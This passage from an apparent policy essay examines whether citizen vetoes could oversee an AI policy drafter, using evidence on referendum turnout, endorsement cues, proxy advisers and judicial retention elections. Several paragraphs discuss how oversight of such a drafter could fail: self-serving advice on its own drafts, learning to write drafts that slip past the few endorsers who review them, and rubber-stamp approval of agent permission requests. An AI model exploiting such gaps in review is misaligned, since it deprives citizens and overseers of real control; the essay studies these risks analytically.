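Rotation by interest, by contrast, can let a draft survive that most people would veto. Suppose a draft lets tanneries discharge more waste, so that 50 people gain a lot and 950 each lose a little. If everyone votes, the veto wins by 950 to 50. If all 50 who gain vote but only 4% of the 950 do, the veto fails by 38 to 50.

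Suppose another draft closes bus routes that 100 people depend on, and 70% of the other 900 mildly favour the saving. With full turnout, the veto fails by 370 votes to 630. If all the bus users vote but only 10% of the others do, it succeeds by 127 to 63. Rotation thus protects a minority with a lot at stake, whether that minority is defending its bus service or its profits.

Rotation also works only if people can vote on some questions without being drawn into others. *Voter turnout and selective abstention in concurrent votes*, the Swiss study that linked skipped questions to their importance, found that people's decision to turn out depended on the question they valued most and on the combined value of all the questions that day. Putting each draft on its own day would keep the groups separate but cause the most fatigue. Kostelka recommends holding votes together to raise turnout, but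 that would bring back the long ballot.

Low turnout hurts a veto's chances most when the veto needs support from a minimum share of all citizens. If the minimum is 25%, a veto needs 56% of the votes cast when turnout is 45%, and 83% when turnout is 30%. Italy has a similar rule. Voters can repeal a law by referendum only if more than half of those eligible take part, so people who want to keep a law can help keep it by staying home. In June 2025 about 30% took part, and all five proposals failed even though most of those who voted supported each one.

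## Can endorsements replace reading the proposals?

Few citizens could read everything an AI drafter wrote, so most would vote on cues, which are short signals, such as endorsements, that voters use instead of studying the proposal. The best-known evidence that cues work comes from a dispute over car insurance in California.

### Five insurance measures

In November 1988, with premiums high and rising fast and the legislature deadlocked, Californians voted on five competing measures to change how insurers set their rates and paid claims. Trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, a legislator and an insurance executive put forward 101, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed 103, and the insurance industry wrote 104 and 106. The campaigns spent more than $80 million. Most of it came from insurers, who spent some of their money through groups with consumer-friendly names. Neither major party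 had backed any of the five, so party loyalty gave voters little help in choosing. A month before the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* reported 50% support for Nader's measure and 28% for the industry's no-fault plan. Nader's was the only one of the five to pass.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used an exit poll in Los Angeles County to find out whether poorly informed voters had voted like well-informed ones. He asked people how they had voted, which of the measures would do each of four things, such as introduce no-fault insurance or limit lawyers' fees, and what position the insurance industry had taken on each measure. He compared people who knew many of the facts and the industry's position, people who knew only the position, and people who knew neither. A later reanalysis of his data added a fourth group,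 people who knew the facts but not the position. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's yes vote and that of the people who knew both.

| Measure | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the facts | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial lawyers) | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 (legislator and insurance executive) | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 (Nader) | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
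| 104 (insurers, no-fault) | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 (insurers, lawyers' fees) | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

People who knew where the insurers stood but not the facts about the proposals voted almost exactly like the best-informed voters. People who knew only the facts differed more from the best informed, and those who knew neither differed by up to 49 percentage points.

The match is so close partly because of how Lupia scored knowledge. He gave people credit for leaving a box blank when the measure did not do what the box described, so someone who answered nothing could score 13 out of 20, and 10 was enough to count as well informed. More than half of simulated guessers would have reached that threshold. If only ticked boxes count and wrong ones lose points, the gap for those who knew only the position rises from about 1 point on average to 6. The gap for those who knew neither stays at about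 26, so the pattern holds but is weaker.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The group that set the standard also knew the industry's position, so the two groups may have voted alike because both followed that cue, and the facts may have added little. People who noticed where the insurers stood probably also differed from those who didn't in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. Finally, the comparison is between totals, and two groups can each vote 60% yes even if many people in one of them picked the wrong side for themselves, as long as the mistakes cancel out.

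### Whether the informed vote better

Lupia took the best-informed voters as his standard without checking whether they voted for what they wanted. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, checked this using interviews with 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008. Early in the interview, student volunteers asked whether voters favoured making utilities use much more renewable energy even if bills went up. Several minutes later, they asked about Proposition 7, which would have required 50% renewable electricity by 2025. Its opponents, funded mostly by utility companies, spent almost $30 million, about three times what its supporters spent.

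About a quarter of voters (26.4%) voted against their own stated preference. Those who knew the utilities' position did no better than those who knew basic facts about the measure, which agrees with Lupia. But neither group did detectably better than people who knew nothing about the measure, which suggests that, on this measure at least, neither knowing the utilities' position nor knowing the facts helped.

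The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because its main analysis used 717 people and split them by several kinds of knowledge. Only 2.4% of them, about 17 people, answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Its measure of a mistake is also debatable. Of those who wanted more renewable energy, 35.7% voted no, while 12.5% of the others voted yes. Burnett and colleagues read the difference as a "defensive no", a habit of rejecting whatever seems complicated. But several environmental groups also opposed Proposition 7 as badly written, so some of those people may have voted no because they understood it.

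### When to believe a stranger

Voters knew what the insurance industry was and what it wanted, but they would know far less about most of the people advising them on an AI's draft. Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins asked when someone can learn from a speaker she doesn't know well. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out their answer as a game in which a voter has to pick one of two options and a speaker, who may lie, tells her which is better.

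Let c be the probability that the speaker wants what the voter wants, and k the probability that he knows which option is better for her. A speaker who knows and shares her interests tells the truth. One who knows and has opposite interests lies. If the voter starts with no idea which option is better, a speaker who doesn't know either will be right half the time. The chance that his advice is right is therefore

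k × c + (1 − k) × ½

If the speaker has an 80% chance of knowing which option is better (k = 0.8) and a 90% chance of sharing the voter's interests (c = 0.9), following his advice gives her the better option 82% of the time. If c is only 0.5, his advice is no better than a coin toss, however expert he is. This matches the general result that a speaker can persuade a voter only if she believes he is more likely than not to share her interests and may know something she doesn't. Persuasion helps her only if both beliefs are also correct.

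Three outside forces can make up for a speaker's doubtful motives. The first is verification, the chance that the voter learns the truth whatever the speaker says. If that chance is 40%, a voter listening to a speaker with c at 0.5 will be right 70% of the time instead of 50%. The second is a penalty for lying. The third is visible effort, since a speaker who has to pay to be heard will stay silent unless the outcome matters to him. Voters could infer from the millions the insurers spent that a great deal was at stake for the industry, whatever the advertisements claimed.

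Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory in a laboratory, where one participant earned a dollar for each coin toss she predicted correctly and another advised her. Hidden die rolls decided whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed and whether he earned money when she was right or when she was wrong. In some rounds he risked a fine for lying, or there was a chance that she would be told the truth. People behaved broadly as the theory predicts. In a telephone experiment with 1,464 people, some heard that a well-known talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. How much this swayed them depended on whether they thought the host knew the subject and usually agreed with them. Lupia argues that ideology matters mainly as a clue to those two things.

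The theory allows that voters will sometimes fail. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia's (1991) doctoral thesis, had already shown that rational voters who lack credible cues can vote for the option they would like least, and that wealthy interests can exploit this. Lupia and McCubbins claim only that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions," rather than full information (press release, Newswise, 1998). A voter who knows that she and a river-conservation group have always agreed can predict a good deal about a discharge rule from the group's endorsement. An endorsement from "Citizens for Clean Growth," a group funded by a tannery, doesn't help her predict anything if she has never heard of the group.

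### Following parliament

Swiss voters receive an official booklet that includes parliament's recommendation on every federal question. *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2013) examines how each canton voted in 555 federal votes between 1848 and 2009. On days with a single question, a canton was 46 percentage points more likely to vote yes when parliament recommended yes than when it recommended no. On days with three questions, the difference was about 9 points larger.

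Records since 1945 also include the advice of the main business, union and farming associations. This advice was correlated with the result too, but Stadelmann and Torgler found no sign that its influence grew when there were more questions, while parliament's did. Parliament's influence was also 6 to 7 points stronger on questions with relatively low turnout for the day. Stadelmann and Torgler conclude that people whose attention is stretched fall back on a source they trust.

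The 46 points can't all be persuasion, since members of parliament often want the same things as the people who elected them. The growth with the number of questions is better evidence that cantons follow parliament. But if the questions that share a day are duller and less disputed than those that get their own, cantons might agree with parliament about them without taking any advice. Stadelmann and Torgler reply that if politicians group the questions they want to pass, parliament's true influence is larger than their estimate. That reply doesn't cover the possibility that the grouped questions are duller and less disputed.

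If busy voters do rely on parliament's advice, the Lupia-McCubbins conditions offer a good case that they are being sensible rather than merely deferential. Parliament knows the subject, voters can remove its members, and the parties that lost the argument in parliament have good reason to tell the public what is wrong with a law. A voter who hears no objection therefore has some reason to trust the law. But Pettit's editor keeps control only if she would have stopped a bad article, and the Swiss results don't show whether voters would have gone against parliament's advice when it was wrong. Finding out would require an independent list of the questions on which parliament gave bad advice.

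Voters who follow parliament's advice are sometimes trusting the body that wrote the proposal. Parliament is recommending its own work when a law it passed goes to an optional referendum, but it is judging someone else's when citizens propose a change to the constitution. Stadelmann and Torgler pool the two, so their figures can't show whether voters give parliament's advice less weight when parliament wrote the text.

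An AI drafter that advised citizens on its own drafts would probably recommend approving all of them, because it would not have submitted a draft it thought they should reject. Its advice therefore wouldn't help citizens tell good drafts from bad ones. In the invented example of useful review, citizens vetoed 70% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones, a discrimination of 65 points. If they followed the drafter's advice on half of all drafts and reviewed the other half as before, they would veto 35% of the bad and 2.5% of the good, and discrimination would fall to 32.5 points. If they instead read nothing and always followed an independent adviser who was right about 80% of good drafts and 80% of bad ones, discrimination would be 60 points.

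The drafter could make its advice more useful by publishing how sure it is about each draft, provided somebody checked its past claims against what happened. But the main difficulty is shared aims (c) rather than knowledge (k), since the drafter may know more about its own draft than anybody else does. People have few ways to judge whether an AI system's aims match theirs or to penalize it for misleading them, though they could fine the organization that runs it.

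### Party cues

Parties are the endorsers most people already know. In *Ballot Box Representation*, Boudreau and MacKenzie tested whether party advice helps Californians vote in line with their own politics. They asked people about policies that had divided the state's lawmakers and used the answers to place each person on a liberal-to-conservative scale. They then placed ballot propositions on the same scale to determine whether each proposal or the existing law was closer to the person's position.

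In surveys before the elections of 2016 and 2020, people's positions on the scale correctly predicted 81% of their choices on ten propositions. Boudreau and MacKenzie ran an experiment on five of the 2016 propositions. One group saw the official positions of the Democratic and Republican parties, a second read a description of what each proposition would probably do, a third saw a map of where they and the proposition stood on the scale, and a fourth received no information. Party positions and policy descriptions both raised the share of people who chose the option nearest their own position, by about as much as the map did. Information helped when people were confused about what a proposition would do.

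This evidence is stronger than Lupia's on one point, because Boudreau and MacKenzie randomly assigned who got the cue, so the difference can't be explained by cue recipients being more interested in politics. The result also suggests that cues and facts can substitute for each other, which is convenient for busy voters and designers of voter guides. California's official guide already includes both, printing an impartial analysis alongside arguments signed by supporters and opponents. Boudreau and MacKenzie have also studied nonpartisan local elections with the legal scholar Christopher Elmendorf, and voters there can still pick the candidates closest to their views without a party label on the ballot.

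But these studies use an ideological standard, and some propositions fit the liberal-conservative scale much less well than others. A draft on calibrating fuel pumps would hardly fit it at all. Party advice on such a draft might reflect the views of whichever member had read it, or of whoever had lobbied that member. People would then be following a cue that is reliable on taxes but gives them little information about fuel pumps.

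### Three tax measures in 2026

Voters used the same cues outside an experiment in November 2026, when California's ballot had fourteen propositions. Proposition 40 proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion. Proposition 41 would have made the state auditor review certain taxes before they reached voters, and Proposition 42 banned new taxes on personal property such as financial assets. Riquelmy explains in *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures* that either measure could cancel Proposition 40, even if it passed, by winning more votes. Someone who wanted the tax therefore had to vote yes on Proposition 40 and no on two others whose titles gave little sign that they affected it.

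A loyal Democrat could find a trusted name on either side of the tax. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, a health workers' union, Senator Bernie Sanders and the state's labour federation supported it, while Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood affiliates opposed it. One committee against Proposition 40 and for Proposition 42 raised more than $333 million, and opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by ten to one.

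Voters rejected Proposition 40, with 52% against, and narrowly approved Proposition 42. Proposition 41 was behind in the count on the day after the election, with 47.6% in favour.

Commentators disagreed about what decided the result. James Adams, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, told Riquelmy that the advertising probably didn't decide it and that the Democrats' mixed signals did. Kimberly Nalder of Sacramento State also pointed to prominent Democrats' opposition, and said that people facing complicated propositions look for cues. Other observers quoted by the Associated Press gave the spending equal weight. We can't tell from the results which mattered more, because the money and the endorsements arrived together. The ten-to-one ratio wouldn't by itself show that the money worked, since donors also give more when they expect to win.

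Adams thought confusion might explain the close results for Propositions 41 and 42, and admitted that he hadn't been sure how to vote himself. The totals don't show whether he was right. In the count on the day after the election, 44.4% had voted for the tax and 54.3% for the ban. These add up to less than 100%, so it's possible that nobody voted for both, but it's also possible that many people did and that others rejected both. Cast vote records would show how many people voted for both, but some of them might have done so deliberately, for example because they wanted this tax but no others like it.

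Nobody campaigned or spent money on Proposition 5, which would separate the vote to recall an official from the vote to replace him. Democrats supported it, but according to Nalder, voters had little information besides the text. The day after the election, it led by 50.3% to 49.7%. An endorsement can't guide voters who haven't heard about it, and most of an AI drafter's proposals would get even less publicity than Proposition 5 did.

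### Endorsers have to read too

If citizens rely on endorsers, somebody at each endorsing organization has to examine the drafts. If assessing each draft properly took four hours, an organization facing 3,000 drafts a year would need 12,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. A national party or a large union could manage that, but a tenants' association couldn't. At 30,000 drafts, each organization would need about sixty staff, and perhaps only governments, big companies and the richest lobbies could still assess every draft.

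Small groups could specialize, with anglers reading the drafts on rivers and tenants reading the drafts on rent. This works well as long as a draft's title shows whom it affects. Anglers might miss a change to river policy in the appendix of a draft on port fees, and the fewer people read outside their own field, the easier it is to hide a change there. Bar associations, which rate judges for voters, have an easier task because the list of judges is short and predictable.

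Overstretched endorsers may also start to copy each other. Suppose five groups advise the public, each is right about 80% of drafts, and a fifth of voters follow each group. If the groups judge independently, at least three of them are right about 94% of the time, so the public does better than any single group. If all five take their view from the same analyst, the public is right only 80% of the time. Voters would still see five endorsements, and would probably find them more convincing than one.

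### Shareholders and their advisers

Large investors have faced this problem for decades. A listed company asks its shareholders each year to approve its directors, its auditor and usually its executives' pay. Managers write most of these proposals, so shareholders' power is mostly to accept or reject them. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, voted on more than 170,000 proposals at about 18,000 meetings in the year to June 2023. Its team of about 70 people averaged roughly ten decisions each per working day.

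Many funds buy advice from proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have dominated the market. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds that had more to gain from doing their own research, or could do it at lower cost, were more likely to form their own view, as Downs would have predicted.

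Measuring an adviser's influence is difficult because ISS tends to oppose proposals that shareholders dislike anyway. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen addressed this problem by comparing companies just above and just below a cut-off that ISS used in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined executive pay more closely at companies whose shareholder returns fell below the cut-off. The two groups were nearly alike, but those below were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation lowered support for the pay proposal by about 25 percentage points.

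Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan had reached a much smaller figure in *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010). They studied uncontested director elections and, after controlling for other factors that might turn both ISS and shareholders against a candidate, estimated that ISS's advice moved only 6% to 10% of votes. The two results may both be right, since pay is a technical subject on which investors might want more help. The 2010 estimate also depends on the researchers having accounted for every other influence on the vote. Shareholders usually approve pay by around 90%, so even a drop of 25 points would leave most proposals with a majority.

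Companies nevertheless dislike such drops and change their plans to avoid them. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) found that many companies altered executive pay before the vote to fit the advisers' guidelines, and that their share prices fell slightly when they did. In Pettit's terms, shareholders had inhibitory control over pay, but the advisers set its direction, and investors seem to have thought that direction slightly wrong. An AI drafter that learned which drafts a few big endorsers reject might similarly write to please them, and any kind of problem they consistently missed would then go unnoticed in thousands of policies.

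Andrey and Nadya Malenko show in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (2019) how good advice can lead to worse voting decisions. In their mathematical model, each shareholder can pay to do her own research, buy the adviser's recommendation or do neither. The recommendation is cheaper, so some shareholders who would have done research buy it instead, and the vote loses their independent information. The adviser then improves decisions only if its recommendations are accurate enough to make up for that loss. Citizens have less to lose because they already do little research on most policies. But a convenient official endorsement might displace the work of the journalists and campaigners who do study drafts.

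Some large investors are now leaving the proxy advisers. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported from an internal memo that JPMorgan's asset-management arm was cutting ties with them. It would instead use an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings and advise its portfolio managers on votes in the United States. Glass Lewis, one of the advisers, had already said it would stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client.

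JPMorgan's switch shows that a major investor considers AI good enough to advise on thousands of votes a year, but it doesn't show that the advice is better. To measure that, someone would have to compare the tool's recommendations with the advisers' on the same proposals, and have some way of telling afterwards which were right. Switching to AI tools would reduce shared mistakes if each fund's tool reached its own conclusions. But if most funds built their tools on the same two or three language models, a flaw in one model could move more votes than ISS ever did, and citizens who took voting advice from AI would face the same risk. Fund managers have a legal duty to vote in their clients' interest, and most of their clients want the same thing, a higher return. Citizens, however, disagree about what a good policy is, so no single adviser could serve them all, even if its advice were accurate.

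## What do people do when they can veto each item on a long list?

In much of the United States, voters decide every few years whether sitting judges may stay in office. These retention elections are the closest electoral match to a citizen veto over many AI drafts. Somebody else usually chose the judges, who run unopposed, and voters can only keep or reject them. One ballot can list dozens of judges whom most voters have never heard of.

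Votes on judges are an imperfect comparison for votes on policy, because voters can assess a judge's years of past work, while a new draft policy has no record to examine. A judge's career is also at stake. But no other election asks ordinary people for so many separate vetoes at once.

### Fifty defeats in thirty years

*Judicial Retention Elections* (Dann and Hansen, 2001) summarises a study by Larry Aspin and William Hall of 3,912 retention elections held in ten states between 1964 and 1994. Only fifty judges lost, or 1.3%. Of those, 28 were in Illinois, the one state where a judge needs 60% of the vote rather than a simple majority, and all but one of the 28 had won at least half. With a 50% threshold everywhere, voters would have removed 23 judges.

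The average yes vote for judges fell from almost 85% in 1964 to 69% in 1992, then recovered slightly. Over the whole period, more than a third of the people who cast a ballot left the judicial questions blank, compared with about 7% for California's propositions in 2024. Blanks don't count against a judge. If they did, a judge with 69% of the vote and a third of ballots blank would have the support of only 46% of voters and would lose.

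Voter education programmes did not reliably reduce roll-off, the share of voters who cast a ballot but leave an item blank. Aspin and Hall found that roll-off rose with the population of the voting district, perhaps because larger districts have more judges on the ballot.

A low removal rate doesn't show how well voters tell one judge from another, but Tennessee's 1996 election gives some evidence. Three appeal judges on the statewide ballot each won 65% or 66% of the vote, with between 282,000 and 288,000 yes votes, which suggests that most people treated the three alike. A fourth judge, Penny White of the state supreme court, got 238,000 yes votes and lost with 45%. Opponents had attacked her as soft on crime after she joined a decision that overturned a death sentence.

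By those figures, about 529,000 people voted on White, roughly 90,000 more than on each of the other judges. She got about 50,000 fewer yes votes than each of them and about 140,000 more no votes. So the campaign against her seems to have worked largely by drawing in people who would otherwise have left the judges' part of the ballot blank. Tennessee did not yet have an official evaluation of its judges, so voters had to rely on advertising and what the two sides sent them.

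Removing a judge this way costs a lot of money. In 1986, the two sides spent more than $11 million on the campaign over California's chief justice, Rose Bird, who had voted to reverse all 61 death sentences she reviewed. Voters removed her and two colleagues. Four years later, nobody organised against the five justices on the ballot. A campaign that removed a Nebraska supreme court judge in 1996 cost an estimated $200,000. At that price, opposing 3,000 AI drafts a year would cost $600 million, so most bad drafts would face no campaign.

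### Sixty-one judges in Cook County

Cook County, which contains Chicago, has some of the longest lists of judges. A circuit judge there needs a 60% yes vote to win another six-year term, according to Injustice Watch, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the county's courts. *‘Vote “yes” for all of us’* (Dukmasova, 2026) describes how the judges campaign and raise money as a group. The message suits the weakest judges best, because a voter who says yes to everyone helps them as much as it helps the strongest judges.

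In November 2026, voters kept all 61 Cook County circuit judges on the ballot. In the certified results, a record 19 of them had less than 70% support (Herzog, 2026, *Every Cook County circuit judge wins retention, but voter scrutiny is growing*). The day after the election, three judges with negative ratings from bar associations (lawyers' professional groups) were just above the 60% they needed to stay in office (Herzog, 2026, *All Cook County circuit judges on track to win retention*).

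Bar associations are the main source of advice on these judges. Thirteen of them publish joint ratings in the *Judicial Elections Guide* (2026), and the Chicago Bar Association issues its own. Leyhane (2010), a lawyer who blogs about the county's judicial elections, concluded from that year's returns that ratings and endorsements matter. The table shows his 2010 figures alongside later ones from Leyhane (2014), Leyhane (2022) and Leyhane (2024). Most of the figures come from incomplete counts.

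| Year | Ratings the judge received | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Favourable from every association | 78.25% |
| 2010 | Unfavourable from every association | 63.6% |
| 2010 | Unfavourable from three, favourable from several others | 63.5% |
| 2014 | Unfavourable from the Chicago Bar Association | 72.6% |
| 2022 | Unfavourable from every association | 63.5% in Chicago, 61% in the suburbs |
| 2024 | Unfavourable from every association that reported | 53.7% in Chicago, 62.9% in the suburbs |

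Only the last of these judges was removed. In 2010, the best-rated judge in the table finished almost 15 points ahead of the worst-rated, and both kept their seats. Counting only removals would therefore miss that many voters had told them apart.

A rough model of how that happens assumes that everyone either followed the ratings or ignored them and voted the same way on both judges. Under that assumption, about 15% of voters followed the ratings, and the rest voted yes on both judges by about three to one. If the rest kept voting that way, a fifth of voters would have to follow the ratings to push the badly rated judge below 60% yes, and a third to push her below 50%. A veto can therefore fail even when tens of thousands of people use it well.

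The lawyers may not account for the whole gap. Chicago's two main newspapers also opposed at least one of the poorly rated judges in 2010, so some voters may have followed the papers instead. In 2014, the only judge the Chicago Bar Association opposed did about as well as the others, most of whom got between 70% and 75%. Voters may miss an objection from only one association. Injustice Watch reported that in 2022, the two judges who came closest to losing were the only ones with negative ratings from more than one association.

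A bad rating doesn't always mean a bad judge, either. The judge who received 61% in the suburbs in 2022 got negative ratings because she did not submit to evaluation. Voters may reasonably hold that against her, but it is weak evidence about her work in court.

### The judge who lost

Cook County voters occasionally remove a judge. In 2018, they did so for the first time since 1990, according to Injustice Watch. In 2020, the only judge below 60% in the early count had already resigned, after a state commission found that he had behaved inappropriately towards women. In Law360's *Chicago's Judges Kept Their Seats In Retention Races*, an activist lawyer who had campaigned against the judge removed in 2018 said retention was becoming "less of a rubber stamp process" with every election.

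The 2024 ballot listed 78 judges, and voters kept 77 of them (Leyhane, 2024). The one they removed was the only judge whom every reporting bar association had advised them to remove. If a "bad" judge is one whom all the associations opposed, voters removed the only bad judge and kept all the good ones, for a discrimination of 100 points. But that score is based on a single bad judge, who received more than 58% of the vote and would have stayed in office in most other states.

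The discrimination figure also depends on which judges count as bad. Like the first judge, a second judge that year faced questions about where he lived, and the chief judge referred both to the state's Judicial Inquiry Board. According to Injustice Watch, the Chicago Bar Association turned against the second judge only on the eve of the election, when close to a million voters had already cast their ballots. He won, and if he counts as bad too, discrimination drops to 50 points. Comparing early votes with election-day votes might show how much the late warning mattered, though people who vote early may differ from those who wait.

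News coverage alone seems to have less effect. In 2025, a man allegedly set a woman on fire on a train after a Cook County judge had released him with an ankle monitor. The case drew wide attention, but the judge had 71% of the vote in the 2026 returns, according to CBS News' *Cook County judge who released man that set woman on fire*. If that figure held, she did better than at least 19 of her colleagues. The Chicago Bar Association had rated her "qualified" and said that one decision doesn't give a complete picture of a judge. Some voters may have agreed, while others may not have recognised her name in a list of 61.

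The association says 75,000 people used its recommendations in that election, which CBS News puts at about a tenth of the county's voters. The share could be closer to a twentieth, because about 1.4 million people voted on the judge who lost in 2024. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told CBS News that he skips most judges and votes against any the associations don't recommend. This lets him review the whole list in a few minutes.

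The record 19 judges with less than 70% support are harder to interpret. Herzog reads this as growing scrutiny, which would be right if more voters had begun to pick out particular judges. But support would also fall if voters had become more hostile to all judges, as they seem to have done in many states between 1964 and 1992. Comparing support for well-rated and badly rated judges would help to distinguish these explanations, because scrutiny should widen the gap between the two groups, while general hostility should lower support for both by about the same amount.

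### The same vote in other states

Nebraska's results look more like a rubber stamp. Wendling reports in *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office* that all 48 judges on the ballot were ahead in early returns from November 2026. Nebraskans last removed a judge in 2008. In the state bar association's poll of lawyers who appear before the judges, only 38.5% recommended another term for one judge, yet she had about 75% of the vote.

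The closest race was in Omaha's Douglas County, where a judge whom lawyers recommended led with 56%. His lead of nearly 19,000 votes exceeded the number of ballots left to count, so he could not lose. The judge with the worst rating had a much higher share of the vote. Part of the gap between the two probably reflects where they sit. An appeal judge whose district covers part of Douglas County had 62%, which suggests that voters around Omaha are harder on judges generally. They also had up to 15 judges to consider, compared with as few as two elsewhere in the state.

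Florida's voters have never removed a judge in a retention election. In 2026 they kept a supreme court justice and 22 appeal judges, according to The Florida Trib's *Supreme Court Justice Carlos Muñiz, 22 district court judges all remain on* (2026). One of the appeal judges won more than 60% of the vote despite an open misconduct case before the supreme court. The justice had 57.72% in the next day's count, which would have lost him his seat in Illinois, where judges need 60%.

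Alaskans voted out two judges on the same day, which they had done only once before, in 1982. The Alaska Judicial Council, an official body, had advised voters to remove both, its first such advice since 2014. It found that one judge had been impatient and discourteous to court employees. It said the other had signed affidavits that let him collect his pay even though a case had been waiting too long for his decision. The judges were losing by 16 and 18 points in early results, according to KNBA's *Alaska voters fire two Kenai judges, following judicial council's recommendation* (2026).

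By the council's standard, Alaskans told good judges from bad ones without error. But if most of them followed the council, this result measures how much they trust it, and they would have removed two good judges just as readily had the council been wrong about them. Voters may heed the council's warnings because it issues so few. Alaska also mails the evaluations to every registered voter. In 2001, Dann and Hansen counted five states with official evaluation programmes, including Alaska and Arizona but not Nebraska or Florida.

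Official evaluations don't always decide how people vote. In 2026, Arizona voters removed three judges by margins of less than three points, one of them by only 4,222 votes out of more than a million. *Arizona judge ousters spur push for judicial election reform* (2026) reports that all three had appeared on "vote no" lists from both the left and the right. Only one had drawn criticism for low scores from the state's review commission. Another got 75.8% of the vote in 2022 but 48.7% in 2026. Progressive groups objected to her rulings in favour of the Republican legislature, while the county's Republican committee opposed her without giving a reason.

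A majority can thus veto something without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Voters could veto an AI draft that compromises between two parties for the same reason, even if most of them would prefer it to the existing law. Ann Scott Timmer, the state's chief justice, called the judges "defenseless" and said that some hadn't known about the campaigns against them. She wants to consider raising the share of no votes needed to remove a judge. A higher threshold would have kept all three in office, but it would make removal even harder in a state where people vote as they do in Nebraska.

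Arizona voters also chose to keep their long list. In 2024, 77.7% rejected a proposal to hold retention votes only on judges who had failed the commission's standards. To save time, the commission has since stopped voting on each judge individually, and now approves them all in one motion unless a member asks to take one out.

### A rubber stamp or a good list?

When people almost never use a veto, they may be approving everything without review, but there may also be little worth vetoing. Nebraska's lawyers recommended keeping 47 of 48 judges. If the same share of judges had deserved removal in Aspin and Hall's study, a perfect electorate would have removed about 82 of the 3,912. Voters removed fifty, which isn't far off. But nobody knows whether they removed the right fifty, and in 2026 Nebraska's voters kept the one judge the lawyers would have removed.

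Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, often ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests.

Good screening is the usual explanation for why voters keep so many judges, and it may well be right in Alaska, but it works less well for Cook County. Alaska's council vets applicants before the governor appoints them, and its director, Susanne DiPietro, told KNBA that almost all of the people who get through turn out to be successful judges. Cook County judges typically win their seats in partisan elections, and more than thirty of the county's judicial races had only one candidate in 2020. If screening were the whole explanation, voters should remove noticeably more judges where it is weaker. Cook County voters have removed very few since 1990, even though the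 county's threshold makes removal easier. Screening also can't explain why a judge whom most lawyers want gone wins three quarters of the vote.

### How an unused veto can deter

Another possibility is that judges behave well because they know voters could remove them. Pettit's inhibitory control works like this, and it could make a veto valuable even if nobody ever used it. Suppose a judge could gain G by doing something voters would object to, and that losing her seat would cost her L. If her chance of removal is r<sub>b</sub> when she does it and r<sub>g</sub> when she doesn't, the threat deters her when

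(r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>g</sub>) × L > G

To use invented figures, if an elected official's seat is worth $1 million to her and misbehaving would raise her chance of losing it from 1% to 6%, the added risk outweighs any gain from misbehaving below $50,000. Voters could go decades without removing anyone and still have this effect.

The threat of a veto deters a judge from misbehaving only if misbehaving raises her chance of removal, so voters must be able to tell good conduct from bad. A veto that removed 30% of judges at random would deter no misconduct, because each judge would run the same risk however she behaved. It would also discourage good people from applying. Timmer fears that this has begun to happen in Arizona, and says some sitting judges have told her they regret taking the job.

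The threat of being voted out appears to change how judges sentence. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), examined more than 22,000 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania, where trial judges face retention elections every ten years. Judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached. In the cases they studied, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,800 years of additional prison time to this effect.

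These judges were responding to a vote they were very likely to win, so a veto that voters almost never use can have large effects. But longer sentences are not necessarily better. Huber and Gordon argue that voters know little about most sentences and notice one that seems too lenient more readily than one that seems too harsh, so a judge who wants to be safe errs on the harsh side.

The threat could be much weaker for an AI drafter than for a judge. A judge who loses a vote loses her job, while a drafter loses only one draft out of thousands. If drafts take almost no effort to produce, it can submit a slightly different version the next week. To make L large enough to matter, a government would have to penalise the organisation that runs the drafter, perhaps by ending its contract after a certain number of vetoes. The organisation might then stop submitting good drafts that could be unpopular.

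### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what judges do and how voters respond:

| Explanation | Conduct as a vote approaches | Conduct once no further vote is possible | A judge exposed as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | No change | No change | Usually keeps the seat |
| Good screening | No change | No change | Usually loses it |
| Deterrence | Moves towards what voters notice | Moves back | Usually loses it |

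The Pennsylvania sentences fit the third row in the first column. Filling the next column would require data on judges so close to compulsory retirement that they will never face another vote. If these judges gave shorter sentences after their last election, but colleagues of the same age who still had an election ahead did not, deterrence would be the most likely reason. Comparing them with younger judges would be less useful, because judges may change with age anyway.

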